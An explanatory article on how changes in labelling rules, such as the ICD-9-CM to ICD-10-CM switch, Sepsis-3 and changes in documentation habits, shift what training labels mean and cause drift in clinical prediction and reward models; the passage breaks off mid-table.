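# Shifts in label meaning as a hidden cause of drift in what models learn

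## What a label means and how that meaning can change

A predictive model usually learns from cases that each come with a recorded answer, called a label. Researchers gather thousands of these cases and adjust the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. A label may be a diagnosis code on a hospital bill or one person's judgment that a chatbot's first reply was better than its second. People assign labels by some standard, and they occasionally revise the standard without renaming the label. A model trained on these labels learns whatever they meant to the people who recorded them.

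If a patient returned to an American hospital for further treatment six weeks after a heart attack, a coder would have given the same chart a different diagnosis code in 2016 than in 2014. In 2014 the code would have been for acute myocardial infarction (heart attack), because ICD-9-CM, the coding system then in use, counted an infarction as acute for eight weeks. That limit appears in the reference entry *2015 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 410* and in the official wording for later admissions, which Coding Ahead, a site for medical coders, reproduces. In 2015 American hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM, which shortened the window to four weeks, as ICD10monitor's *How 2018 Impacts ICD-10-CM Cardiology Diagnosis Coding* notes. Under the current wording, in CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026), a patient who still needs care for the infarction after four weeks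 gets an aftercare code. A healed infarction that needs no more care may get the code for an old one.

A researcher who pools the records under the single heading "acute myocardial infarction" will have identical charts labeled yes in 2014 and no in 2016, even though the condition of the patient's heart is the same in both years.

### From patient to dataset

A training label begins with a case, which is observed and recorded. A labelling rule is then used to turn the record into a label, which is added to a dataset. People make choices at each stage, and each choice can change what the label means.

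The case consists of the patient and the construct, which is what somebody wants to know about the patient. The construct is already partly a human decision. For example, acute kidney injury is a set of signs that the kidneys are failing, whatever the cause, and it has two recent definitions, RIFLE and KDIGO. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) conclude in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* that good performance on such labels is only as valuable as the criteria behind them.

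The next step is observation, which is selective. Doctors commonly measure troponin-T, a blood marker of heart damage, only when they think a heart attack is probable, so a missing result also carries information. Someone then writes the record, and a coder assigns codes from it. For dementia, the CDC tells coders to base severity only on the provider's documentation and to assign "unspecified severity" when the documentation doesn't state it. A ward that starts recording severity will therefore produce different codes for the same kind of patient.

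The labelling rule turns the record into a label, and it can add meaning that nobody wrote down. American coders presume that a patient's high blood pressure caused their heart failure unless the chart clearly rules that out. They code pain after an operation as acute unless the notes specify otherwise. If the CDC reversed either default, coders would assign different codes to many charts even if doctors wrote the same notes.

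Labeling rules also change in small research projects. *PrionNER* (2026) is a collection of medical literature on prion disease in which two annotators labeled terms by type. Their first guideline left "brain" unlabeled, while the final one labeled it an anatomical location and began counting "died" and "death" as complications. The team resolved these differences and applied the final guideline throughout, so the published dataset is uniform. Hospitals rarely go back and recode ten years of billing records in this way.

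People also assign labels for their own purposes. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that providers use diagnosis codes for billing, not research. Facilities also have incentives to under-report some outcomes and over-report others. In an example from Ghassemi and colleagues, a pneumonia code could mean only that somebody screened the patient for pneumonia.

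Finally, the dataset builder decides which records get a positive label. One could define cardiovascular disease by whether certain phrases appear in clinical notes. Chen and colleagues warn that women with acute heart trouble can have different symptoms from men and get delayed care, so labels made this way may be skewed by sex. Another team could use diagnosis codes from the same hospital's records and publish a different variable under the same name.

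### Notation and definition

Let X be the inputs a model receives, such as test results or an image. Y\* is the construct, the thing in the world that the label should stand for, and Y is the label somebody recorded. S_t is the labelling rule at time t, including both the written standard and the unwritten habits of documenting and coding.

A model fitted to pairs of X and Y estimates P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the inputs. That is a statement about labels, and only indirectly about patients. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of radiologists who outline brain tumours by eye on scans. Any model trained on the outlines learns to copy "this particular manual annotation process", in their words, and not the true anatomy underneath. It is more honest, then, to write the rule into the formula, as P(Y|X,S_t). For a yes-or-no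 label it splits into two parts:

P(Y=1 | x, S_t) = a_t(x) · p(x) + b_t(x) · (1 − p(x))

Here p(x) is the probability that the construct is present in a case with inputs x. The labelling rule in force at time t gives a yes with probability a_t(x) when the construct is present and b_t(x) when it is absent. The rule determines a_t and b_t, while p is a fact about the world. Training data contain only the labels that result from all three together.

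A label-meaning shift is a change in S_t that alters P(Y|X,S_t) for at least some inputs. This includes a manual revision that changes the labels for only one narrow class of cases, but not a rewording that changes no labels.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) studies the most clear-cut version of the problem, in which an explicit program Q_t turns a stored record z into a label. A change to the program affects exactly those records for which Q_t(z) ≠ Q_{t+1}(z). If a bank lowers its threshold for flagging transactions from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between the two amounts change label. In the heart-attack case, the affected charts are those from weeks five to eight.

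The model's inputs may not be enough to identify those charts. Lamaakal distinguishes the full record, to which the rule applies, from the smaller set of inputs available at prediction time. Suppose a model receives blood results and age but no date for the infarction. Of 100 admissions with identical inputs, 80 fall in the first four weeks after the infarction and 20 in the next four. All 100 are acute under the old rule but only 80 are under the new one, so P(Y=1|x) drops from 1.0 to 0.8. The new rule changes the labels of 20 specific admissions, but the inputs don't distinguish them from the other 80, so the change appears only as a lower probability for all 100.

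### Changes that look similar

The technical literature has several related terms. Castro and colleagues use "annotation shift", which is close to label-meaning shift. "Concept shift" is more common and looser. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses it for a change in P(Y|X) that comes from diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines or outcome definitions. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) use it for a change in P(Y|X) while the inputs stay stable. Their example is a revised treatment protocol, which changes what happens to patients but need not change the labelling rule.

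An invented example helps to distinguish these. A hospital tests 1,000 patients for a disease. Of the 200 who test positive, 160 have it; of the 800 who test negative, 40 have it. In the first year, the coders label every patient who has the disease "ill" and nobody else. Each later row of the table shows the first year with one change.

| What changes | "Ill" labels per 1,000 | Share labelled "ill" after a positive test | Share labelled "ill" after a negative test | An old chart, coded again today |
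|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 200 | 80% | 5% | Same label |
| Inputs: 400 patients test positive | 350 | 80% | 5% | Same label |
| Prevalence: half as many patients are ill | 100 | 64% | 2.3% | Same label |
| Random noise: coders flip one label in ten | 260 | 74% | 14% | May differ, in either direction |
| The world: a vaccine halves illness among those who test positive | 120 | 40% | 5% | Same label |
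| The rule: "ill" now requires a second sign, which half of the ill patients with a positive test lack | 120 | 40% | 5% | 80 of the 200 "ill" labels disappear |

In the prevalence row, P(Y|X) falls from 80% to 64% even though the labeling rule stays the same. With fewer ill patients, a larger share of the positive tests are false alarms. P(X|Y), the way the disease shows up in the test, stays fixed, so developers can often correct a model by reweighting it to the new prevalence. Much of the literature calls this "label shift", an unfortunate name because the meaning of the label has not changed.

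If coders make random errors at the same rate every year, the model's predictions will be less confident than they should be, but the errors won't cause drift because they don't shift the labels in a consistent direction.

The last two rows have identical numbers, so no statistic computed from X and Y alone can distinguish them, however many patients the hospital adds. Butler and colleagues make the general point that different causes can produce the same statistical pattern but require different remedies. The old labels remain true of the old patients after the vaccine, but the rule change leaves the hospital with two incompatible descriptions of the same kind of patient. Recoding the old charts would distinguish the two cases if the change was to the written rule. If doctors' documentation habits changed instead, the old charts reflect the old habits, and recoding them may miss the change.

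A change in people's values is even harder to identify. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two chatbot replies one year, and only 40 of 100 do the next. People may have come to want shorter answers, in which case Y\* has changed and the new labels are correct for the present. Or the developer's new instructions may tell raters to mark down padding, in which case S_t has changed. Having today's raters judge the old replies under today's instructions can't distinguish these explanations, because the preference would reverse in either case. Distinguishing them requires holding the instructions fixed while varying the raters, or the reverse.

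### Definition-level shifts

Butler and colleagues also sort shifts by their source, which is more useful here than the statistical sorting. One class covers changes in who the patients are, and another covers changes in how institutions select, treat and measure them. The third, "definition-level shifts", covers changes in how medicine quantifies, codes and understands clinical states. These shifts can change what the data mean without changing their quality. Besides the revised criteria for sepsis, they cite COVID-19, which had no diagnosis code of its own in ICD-10 until April 2020. Earlier cases were recorded as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model that doesn't account for such changes risks becoming "time-locked" to outdated standards.

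The category is somewhat wider than label-meaning shift. It includes differences in language, as when models trained on Western medical data fail on local descriptions of symptoms, where the problem may lie in the inputs rather than the label. It also excludes some changes that relabel patients. When a more sensitive scanner arrives, doctors find more spread in the same cancers and move patients to a later stage, even though neither the patients' health nor the staging criteria have changed. Butler and colleagues classify this under treatment and measurement. They offer the classes as an aid to thinking, neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and do not measure how often definition-level shifts occur or how much they reduce accuracy.

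### A label that was wrong from the start

A label can also stand for the wrong thing from the start, without any change of rule. American health systems use commercial software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. It predicted what each patient would cost, and its designers used cost as a measure of need. Cost is a convenient measure because it is "available in many data sets" and doesn't need cleaning, Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

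But access to care is unequal, and less money goes to Black patients' care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

In the notation above, Y is cost and Y\* is need, and the gap between them does not depend on any change in S_t. Spending meant the same thing every year, so comparing one year's labels with the next would not have revealed the fault. The researchers found it only by bringing in other evidence of illness. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing another outcome, such as the number of chronic diseases, when need is what matters. For the heart-attack code, by contrast, either definition may be fine, since cardiologists could defend four weeks or eight. The damage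 there comes from mixing the two without knowing it.

### Preference labels and reward models

AI assistants also learn from labels. A developer shows a rater one prompt with two replies, and the rater picks the better reply, which creates a preference label. The construct this label is meant to measure is something like "the more helpful answer", and the labelling rule is the instruction sheet plus the rater's own judgement.

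The developer then trains a reward model, which gives every reply a numerical score, r. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two of them predicts which reply raters will pick. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool for paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a score 0.4 higher for A means that about 60% of raters would choose A. Next, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. People read few of these replies. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference labels, but the labels reflect the raters' standard either way.

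In the earlier example, raters favour the longer reply 60% of the time under one instruction sheet and 40% under the next, so the score gap changes from +0.4 to −0.4. In a diagnosis model, a change of that size would shift a probability by 20 points. Here it reverses the direction of training, from favouring longer replies to favouring shorter ones, because the language model is trained to raise the score, whereas a diagnosis model only reports it. This reversal follows from the formula, but how often real instruction changes cause one has to be measured.

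### What the model has learned

The learned objective is what a trained model in effect predicts or pursues, which may differ from what its builders intended. For a diagnosis model, it is roughly P(Y|X,S_t) under the rules in force when coders recorded the data. For an assistant, it is the behavior that its reward model scores highly.

When a label's meaning changes, a model can learn the wrong objective even though it has learned its training labels correctly. For example, a model that calls a six-week-old infarction acute is wrong only under the later rule, because it has reproduced its 2014 labels and will do well when tested on other charts from 2014.

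A model can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. Butler and colleagues describe software that detects melanoma in photographs of skin, with biopsy results as the labels. Clinicians often mark a suspicious spot before they photograph it, so the model may learn to associate pen marks with cancer and then fail at a clinic with different marking habits. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a similar case in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. The death records were accurate, but a model trained to predict death will learn from them that asthma is protective. AI safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation when the system pursues a goal rather than only making predictions.

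To fix the melanoma software, its developers have to change the photographs, either by painting out the marks or by adding images from clinics that mark differently. Checking the labels would not have helped. The heart-attack model's inputs can stay as they are, but someone has to decide which rule now applies and find labels that follow it. Adding more charts from 2014 would make the model worse, because their labels would reinforce the eight-week rule.

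## Revisions of medical coding systems

The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of diseases, injuries and causes of death, each with its own code. Countries use it for death statistics, and some adapt it for their hospitals. The United States switched from one adaptation, ICD-9-CM, to another, ICD-10-CM, on October 1, 2015. Hospitals and doctors put these codes on the bills they send to insurers. These billing records, called claims data, cover millions of people in a standard format, so researchers often take training labels from them.

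A new edition can split a category. ICD-9-CM had stress fracture codes for five named sites and a single code, 733.95, for all other bones. ICD-10-CM has separate codes for all the likely sites, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), a guide to translating between the two versions. An edition can also merge categories. ICD-9-CM distinguished malignant, benign and unspecified high blood pressure (401.0, 401.1 and 401.9), while ICD-10-CM has the single code I10, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians. ICD-10-CM also shortened the period in which a heart attack is coded as acute from eight weeks to four. Some categories are new, such as T43.016A, for a patient who has taken too little of a tricyclic antidepressant. ICD-9-CM had no codes for underdosing, so researchers can't infer anything about how patients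 took their pills from the lack of such cases before October 2015.

When a revision changes which cases a code covers but keeps the code's name, the change is harder to see in the data than a new code is. Splits and merges become just as hard to see once researchers regroup the codes into one continuous series, which most do because few want to work with 70,000 categories.

### The official mapping tables

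The US government published two tables for converting records between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, one for each direction, called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs). Each row pairs a code with one possible counterpart and has three flags, which mark approximate matches, codes with no counterpart, and codes that can only be expressed by combining several others. Most rows are flagged as approximate. The National Center for Health Statistics tells users that "GEMs are not crosswalks".

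ICD-9-CM code 896.2 covers the traumatic amputation of both feet, complete or partial. ICD-10-CM codes each foot separately and distinguishes complete from partial amputation, so there are four valid translations. Someone with the patient's chart can choose the right one. An analyst who has only the codes must adopt a rule, and the guide offers the example of always using the partial codes. Data converted that way contain no complete amputations of both feet before October 2015, when ICD-10-CM took effect and such cases begin to appear.

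Codes with the same name can also differ in meaning. ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM both have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but only the ICD-10-CM code includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose that had its own code in ICD-9-CM. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* therefore flags the match as approximate. By contrast, the entry *2008 ICD-9-CM Diagnosis Code 632*, which covers missed abortion (a fetus has died early in pregnancy but remains in the womb), describes the code as converting directly to O02.1, also called missed abortion, although the entry gives a limit of 22 weeks and the limit for O02.1 is 20 weeks.

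The effect of a revision on a model depends on which codes the model has to predict. MIMIC-IV, a widely used research dataset from a Boston hospital, contains both ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM codes. In *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024) found that about four in five admissions had at least one diagnosis code with no automatic translation. Five codes accounted for 62% of the translation failures. One was the ICD-10-CM code for an unspecified single episode of major depression, which has two plausible counterparts in ICD-9-CM.

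Yet translation did little harm in their tests. They trained a language model to predict ICD-9 diagnoses from older admission notes, then tested it on newer notes. It scored 79.4 on notes with original ICD-9 codes and 79.7 on notes whose codes they had translated back from ICD-10, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But they had first dropped every admission with an untranslatable code and cut the remaining codes to three digits. Both steps removed disagreements between the two versions, so the result applies mainly to diagnoses that translate cleanly.

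### October 2015

In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems Across the Transition*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) measured how the switch affected the categories that researchers and insurers use. They analyzed claims from January 2010 to December 2017 for more than 18 million privately insured Americans under 65, covering 2.1 billion person-months and 3.4 billion diagnoses. The changeover was almost instantaneous, with 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 recorded in the new codes.

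The researchers sorted the codes with three standard grouping systems and calculated, for each category, how many people per 10,000 had such a diagnosis each month. Then they fitted two straight lines with a break between them:

rate in month m = β₀ + β₁·m + β₂·D + β₃·D·(months since the switch) + seasonal terms

D is 0 before October 2015 and 1 from then on. β₂ is the sudden jump, and β₃ is the change in slope. Ellis and colleagues expressed both as percentages of the September 2015 rate and classed changes of 20% or more as large.

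| Grouping system | Categories | Jumped by 20% or more at the switch | 20% or more away from the old trend by December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters, such as circulatory diseases | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| HHS categories, used to move money between health plans | 127 | 20 | 30 |
| AHRQ categories, common in research and quality reports | 282 | 46 | 61 |

The people in the data hardly changed in age, sex or type of insurance plan that month, and the broad WHO chapters held steady, so a sudden epidemic is a poor explanation for the jumps. The researchers reviewed the diabetes, heart and pregnancy categories and found that most of the jumps came from decisions about which new codes belonged in which group.

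The rate of acute heart attack in the HHS system rose by 131.5% after HHS began to include non-STEMI heart attacks, which lack a particular sign on the electrocardiogram. The AHRQ system already included them, and its heart attack category showed no meaningful change. If all of the HHS growth came from this source, more than half of the positive labels after the switch belonged to patients the old rule left out. A model trained on the earlier years would have learned to label those patients negative. The cut from eight weeks to four had no obvious effect in either system, although one would expect it to lower the count.

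Under ICD-9-CM, doctors recorded diabetes and low blood sugar with separate codes, and the patient could stay in the HHS group for diabetes without complications. ICD-10-CM has a single code for both, which HHS counts as diabetes with a complication. After the switch, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% and diabetes without complications fell by 19.1%. The AHRQ diabetes categories showed no large change, but other AHRQ categories did, including "other complications of pregnancy", which rose by 66.6%.

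Ellis and colleagues did not track how individual patients' codes changed, and a straight-line model can show a break where a trend only curved. Their data also exclude Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Medicare pays some plans more for sicker patients, which gives those plans a stronger reason to code thoroughly.

### One switch, many local versions

Researchers using records from the Veterans Administration, the federal health system for military veterans, tested whether hospitals used the new codes in line with the GEMs. They grouped codes linked by the GEMs into clusters and kept 687 clusters that were in common use. For each cluster, they trained a deep learning model on weekly visit counts from 2001 to September 2015. The model predicted each week's count from the previous 12 weeks of counts and 860 other measures, such as laboratory tests and prescriptions. If the old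 and new codes were equivalent, the predictions should have remained about as accurate after the switch.

For 323 of the 687 clusters, or 47%, the first week's count differed from the prediction by more than four times the model's usual error. The breaks also differed widely between VA sites. Each site served as its own baseline, so having sicker patients would not by itself make a site stand out. The sites belonged to one health system and switched on the same day, but they evidently did not all apply the new codes in the same way. A national correction factor would therefore be wrong for many of them.

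The 47% is not comparable with the roughly 16% in the insurance study, because four times the usual error can be a small change in a very regular series, and the VA clusters are much narrower than most groupings. For broader conditions, *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients FY2014–2016* reports mostly similar rates before and after the switch to ICD-10, but large, unexplained falls in some mental health and substance use disorders.

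Software may account for some local differences. In ten other health systems, *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* found little effect on seven of eight mental health categories, but a spurious fall in the recorded rate of the eighth, a group of psychotic disorders. The paper attributes this fall to the search tools clinicians use to look up diagnoses, because the terms attached to each code influence which one they pick.

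The switch also affected whether hospitals recorded a code. They are supposed to add one for the cause of an injury, such as a fall or a car crash. In 12 states, the share of young adults' injury admissions with such a code fell from 97.1% in September 2015 to 93.4% in October, according to *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends*. The drop was statistically significant in seven of the states.

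### Coding kept changing

Splitting a dataset at October 2015 does not make each half uniform. Ellis and colleagues also found changes in slope of 20% or more in 12 HHS and 27 AHRQ categories. Coders rarely used some of the more specific codes in 2015 and 2016 and took them up only in 2017, so the first year of ICD-10-CM data partly reflects people still learning the system. Codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals, which ICD-9-CM lacked, account for part of the continuing rise in complicated diabetes.

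In late 2017, ICD-10-CM added a code for type 2 heart attacks, I21.A1 (AHA Coding Clinic, *Types of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, 2017). These happen when the heart needs more oxygen than it is getting, without a newly blocked artery. The same update clarified that the older codes I21.0 to I21.4 refer to type 1, the familiar kind with a clot. Those codes have the same numbers and titles in 2016 and 2018 data, but their description is narrower in 2018.

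Changes of this sort predate the new edition. AHA Coding Clinic's *ST Elevation and Non-ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (2005) announced notes clarifying that the old heart attack category covered both STEMI and non-STEMI. English hospitals used ICD-10 throughout the period that *Data-driven discovery of changes in clinical code usage over time* examines, yet the code for acute heart attack rose from 8.0% of the cardiovascular codes studied in March 2012 to 10.9% in April. The code for a subsequent heart attack fell from 1.4% to 0.5%. Some cases may have moved from one code to the other, but that could explain only about a third of the increase.

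### Redefinitions outside the code book

Doctors can also redefine a disease while its code stays the same. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and expert panels have defined it several times. Under Sepsis-2, as hospitals commonly applied it, a patient with a suspected infection had sepsis if at least two of four signs were abnormal: temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Sepsis-3, the revision that Butler and colleagues cite, appeared in February 2016 and requires evidence that organs are failing.

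A patient with pneumonia, a fever and a racing pulse whose organs all work normally has sepsis under the older definition but not under the newer one, Sepsis-3. Another patient with an infection, failing kidneys and low blood pressure may have only one of the four signs used in the older definition, and would then have sepsis only under Sepsis-3. The two groups overlap heavily, but neither contains the other, so raising the threshold on a model trained with the older definition will not make it identify Sepsis-3 cases correctly.

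Sepsis-3 dropped "severe sepsis" as a separate stage, but the 2018 mapping tables still list R65.21, "Severe sepsis with septic shock". Coders in 2018 were therefore applying terms from an older definition to notes by doctors who might have been following either the old or the new one. As a result, the labels have no date of change as clear as the new definition's publication date.

By contrast, doctors recognized COVID-19 before a code for it existed. Cases were coded as pneumonia or similar conditions until April 2020, which contaminates both the pneumonia and COVID-19 labels. A pneumonia model trained on the first months of 2020 learns partly from COVID-19 patients, and a COVID-19 model that treats everyone without the code as healthy is trained on March data in which nobody has the disease. The correct value of the COVID-19 label for those months is "unknown".

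A disease can also be redefined without a matching change in its codes. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) notes that the previous definition did not match ICD-10. In two European countries, fewer than 20% of patients who met the criteria for a type 2 heart attack received any heart attack code. A model trained on those codes would learn to miss most type 2 heart attacks. The new definition has matching codes in ICD-11, the next edition, so recorded heart attacks may rise in countries that adopt these codes, even if heart attacks become no more common.

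### One kidney result under several names

Laboratories use a formula to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Many laboratories used a formula called MDRD before moving to a newer one, CKD-EPI. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) examined data that had separate entries for each formula and for the racial adjustments then in use, so "low eGFR" was six separate outcomes.

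Most of the switch from MDRD to CKD-EPI took place between 2017 and 2018. A model trained on 2017 data to predict a low MDRD result might correctly identify a patient with failing kidneys in 2018. But if the laboratory had recorded the result under CKD-EPI, the patient had no low MDRD result, and the prediction counted as an error. The 2017 model for CKD-EPI had learned from the few laboratories that switched early, and it missed many of the low CKD-EPI results in 2018.

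Ji and colleagues fixed this by merging the six outcomes into one, whose frequency stayed between 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. The 2017 and 2018 models then performed equally well on 2018 patients, each ranking a patient with a low result above one without it about 91% of the time. The merged label still mixes two rules, because the two formulas can give slightly different values for the same blood sample, but this evidently did not hurt the models' performance. Ji and colleagues call the case "label shift", a term that also covers changes in recording. This was a shift in label meaning, since the patients' kidneys had not changed.

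The researchers came across it while testing 1,010 prediction tasks, each for one outcome in one year, to see whether a model trained on the current year's data beat one trained on the previous year's. It did in 98 tasks, 62 of them in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care generally. Laboratory results made up 32 of the remaining 36, and the researchers attribute some of these, including the eGFR outcomes, to changes in how results were recorded. Changed labels were therefore one cause of the decay they observed, but not the main one.

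### The pregnancy checkbox

Changing a form can alter what a label means as much as changing a code can. In 2003 the standard US death certificate gained a set of checkboxes for whether a woman was pregnant when she died or had been in the year before. States adopted the checkboxes one at a time, the last in 2017. Before a state adopted them, officials missed many maternal deaths because nobody had recorded the pregnancy. Some certifiers then introduced new errors by ticking the wrong box, occasionally for women well past childbearing age. The National Center for Health Statistics considered the resulting mix of data so hard to interpret that it published no official national maternal mortality rate for 2008 through 2017.

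All sides agree that the checkbox raised the measured rate. When the agency coded the same deaths with and without it, the rate was more than twice as high with it. The dispute is over how much of the increase was real. In 2016, Marian MacDorman and colleagues adjusted for when each state adopted the checkbox and estimated that the rate in 48 states and Washington, D.C. rose from 18.8 deaths per 100,000 births in 2000 to 23.8 in 2014. In 2024, K.S. Joseph and colleagues instead counted only deaths for which the certificate named pregnancy among the causes. They reported that the rate barely changed, from 10.2 in 1999–2002 to 10.4 in 2018–2021, while the official figures more than doubled. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention objected that this method misses a substantial number of maternal deaths.

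Each team applied one rule to both the early and late years, but the two rules differ. MacDorman's raises the early figures to what the checkbox would have found, including false ticks. Joseph's lowers the late figures to what certifiers wrote out in words, which omits deaths that only the checkbox caught. The two estimates also cover different years, so they contradict each other less than it appears from the headline numbers. A flat rate under Joseph's rule is strong evidence against a doubling, but it cannot exclude a smaller rise among the deaths it omits.

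### Documented and still missed

Code books, journals and form instructions recorded each of these changes when it happened, but people who download a dataset years later may never see those documents. Grundmann and colleagues, who were studying the effect of the new codes, give 2012 as the year of ICD-10's introduction and describe MIMIC-IV's records from 2013 on as ICD-10, although American hospitals switched in October 2015. The error did their experiment little harm because each code in the dataset is identifiable as ICD-9 or ICD-10, but after a redefinition like Sepsis-3, the label itself doesn't show which definition was used.

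Even when the date of a change is known, the dates in the data may be too imprecise to show which records came before it. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV groups patients by the three-year period of their first admission, such as 2014 to 2016. For a sepsis patient in that group, a researcher cannot tell from the released dates whether the doctor made the diagnosis before or after February 2016.

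## Changes in what clinicians write down

When doctors start writing down a diagnosis more often, or for milder cases, two identical patients may get different labels a few years apart, even though the code keeps its number, title and official description. There is usually no notice of such a change, unlike a new edition of a code book, which comes with a publication date and a list of changes. Researchers have studied this closely for sepsis, where they can check the codes against laboratory results and treatments.

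### How sepsis gets into the record

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. No test is definitive, so a doctor has to decide whether the patient has an infection, whether any organs are failing, and whether the infection is the reason. In *Sepsis and the theory of relativity*, Klompas and Rhee (2016) contrast an easy case with a hard one. The easy case is a previously healthy person with fever, headache and low blood pressure who turns out to have meningitis. The hard one is an elderly patient with heart failure and dementia who arrives confused and short of breath, with a slight fever and rising creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly). Either infection or the patient's existing illnesses could explain all of this, and thoughtful doctors often disagree about such cases.

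A doctor may recognize sepsis without naming it in the chart. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals for 2015 to 2017. Physicians on the research team read the charts and found 1,310 cases of severe sepsis, meaning sepsis with organ failure. After adjusting for how they sampled the charts, the researchers estimated that doctors named sepsis in 49.8% of such cases and that coders assigned a code for severe sepsis or septic shock in 30.7%. Cases had a 56.2% chance of getting such a code when doctors named sepsis in the chart, compared with 5.5% when they didn't.

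These figures show how much a writing habit can matter. In the notation used earlier, a_t is the probability that a patient who has the condition gets the label, and here it is

0.498 × 0.562 + 0.502 × 0.055 ≈ 0.307

If doctors began to name sepsis in three-quarters of cases, and coders kept treating named and unnamed cases as before, a_t would rise to about 0.435. The hospitals would then report about 40% more severe sepsis with the same patients, code book and coders. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the unnamed cases tend to be milder, and coders often skip mild cases even when the chart names sepsis.

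Sepsis cases without a code also differ from those with one. Doctors were most likely to name sepsis when four or more organs were failing, and less likely when the infection was pneumonia. A model trained on these codes would learn sepsis mostly from the sickest patients and learn to treat many septic pneumonia patients as negative.

### Explicit codes and combinations

Researchers identify sepsis in claims data in two main ways. One uses the explicit codes, which in ICD-9-CM were 995.92 for severe sepsis and 785.52 for septic shock, the most dangerous form. These codes date only from 2002, and clinicians and coders adopted them slowly. The other method, often called implicit, counts any patient who has both a code for an infection and a code for organ failure, such as pneumonia and acute kidney failure. Researchers have proposed at least five lists of qualifying codes. Having both codes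 also doesn't mean that the infection caused the organ failure, since a patient with pneumonia may have kidney failure because of a drug.

In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) tested both methods against 510 medical records, which physicians reviewed without seeing the codes. Explicit codes identified 32.3% of the patients with sepsis, and 75.2% of the patients with an explicit code had it. Also accepting combinations raised the share identified to 66.0%, but only 31.0% of the patients flagged this way had sepsis. Combinations helped less in the 2019 data described in *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review*. Record review found sepsis in 4.1% of hospital patients, explicit codes in 1.0%, and either type of code in 1.4%.

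The two methods also select different patients. Bouza, Lopez-Cuadrado and Amate-Blanco (2016), in *Use of explicit ICD9-CM codes to identify adult severe sepsis*, sorted 222,846 Spanish hospital stays from 2006 to 2011 by type of code. Of the patients with explicit codes, 54.5% died in the hospital, compared with 29.4% of those with only a combination of codes. The share of cases with explicit codes grew from 51% to 64% over the period, so a researcher who relied on those codes would have captured a growing share of septic patients. The national counts don't show how many of the patients added to the explicit group would have had only a combination of codes a few years earlier.

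### Rising codes, steady patients

Sepsis codes became much more common in American hospitals in the 2000s and early 2010s. Thomas, Jafarzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal trends in the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, sepsis, and medical coding*, checked whether the patients had changed too. They had the billing codes and original measurements for all 62,261 adult admissions to Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis during the first week of each month from 2008 to 2012.

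The rate of coded sepsis rose by 9.7% a year. Meanwhile, the rate of patients with at least two of the four inflammatory signs used in Sepsis-2 fell by 1.8% a year, and the rate of positive blood cultures, which show bacteria in the blood, fell by 6.3%. The average number of diagnosis codes per admission rose by 16.6% a year, so the growth in sepsis codes was part of a general increase in recorded diagnoses.

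Neither comparison measure tracks sepsis closely, however. Inflammatory signs, such as a fever and a fast pulse, appeared in 35.3% of admissions and sepsis codes in only 3.3%, so a real increase in sepsis could have gone unnoticed among the many other patients with those signs. Positive blood cultures miss most cases, since only 17.2% of patients with sepsis had one in the data of Rhee and colleagues. The St. Louis results make a large real increase unlikely at that hospital, but they can't exclude a modest one.

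The 2017 study by Rhee and colleagues is much stronger on this point. They defined sepsis by what hospitals did and measured. A patient had to have a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for hospice or another hospital), and a sign of organ failure, such as a ventilator or a doubling of creatinine. They applied this fixed definition to 7.8 million hospitalizations from 2009 to 2014 and compared the trend with the trend in explicit codes.

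| Measure of sepsis | Change per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
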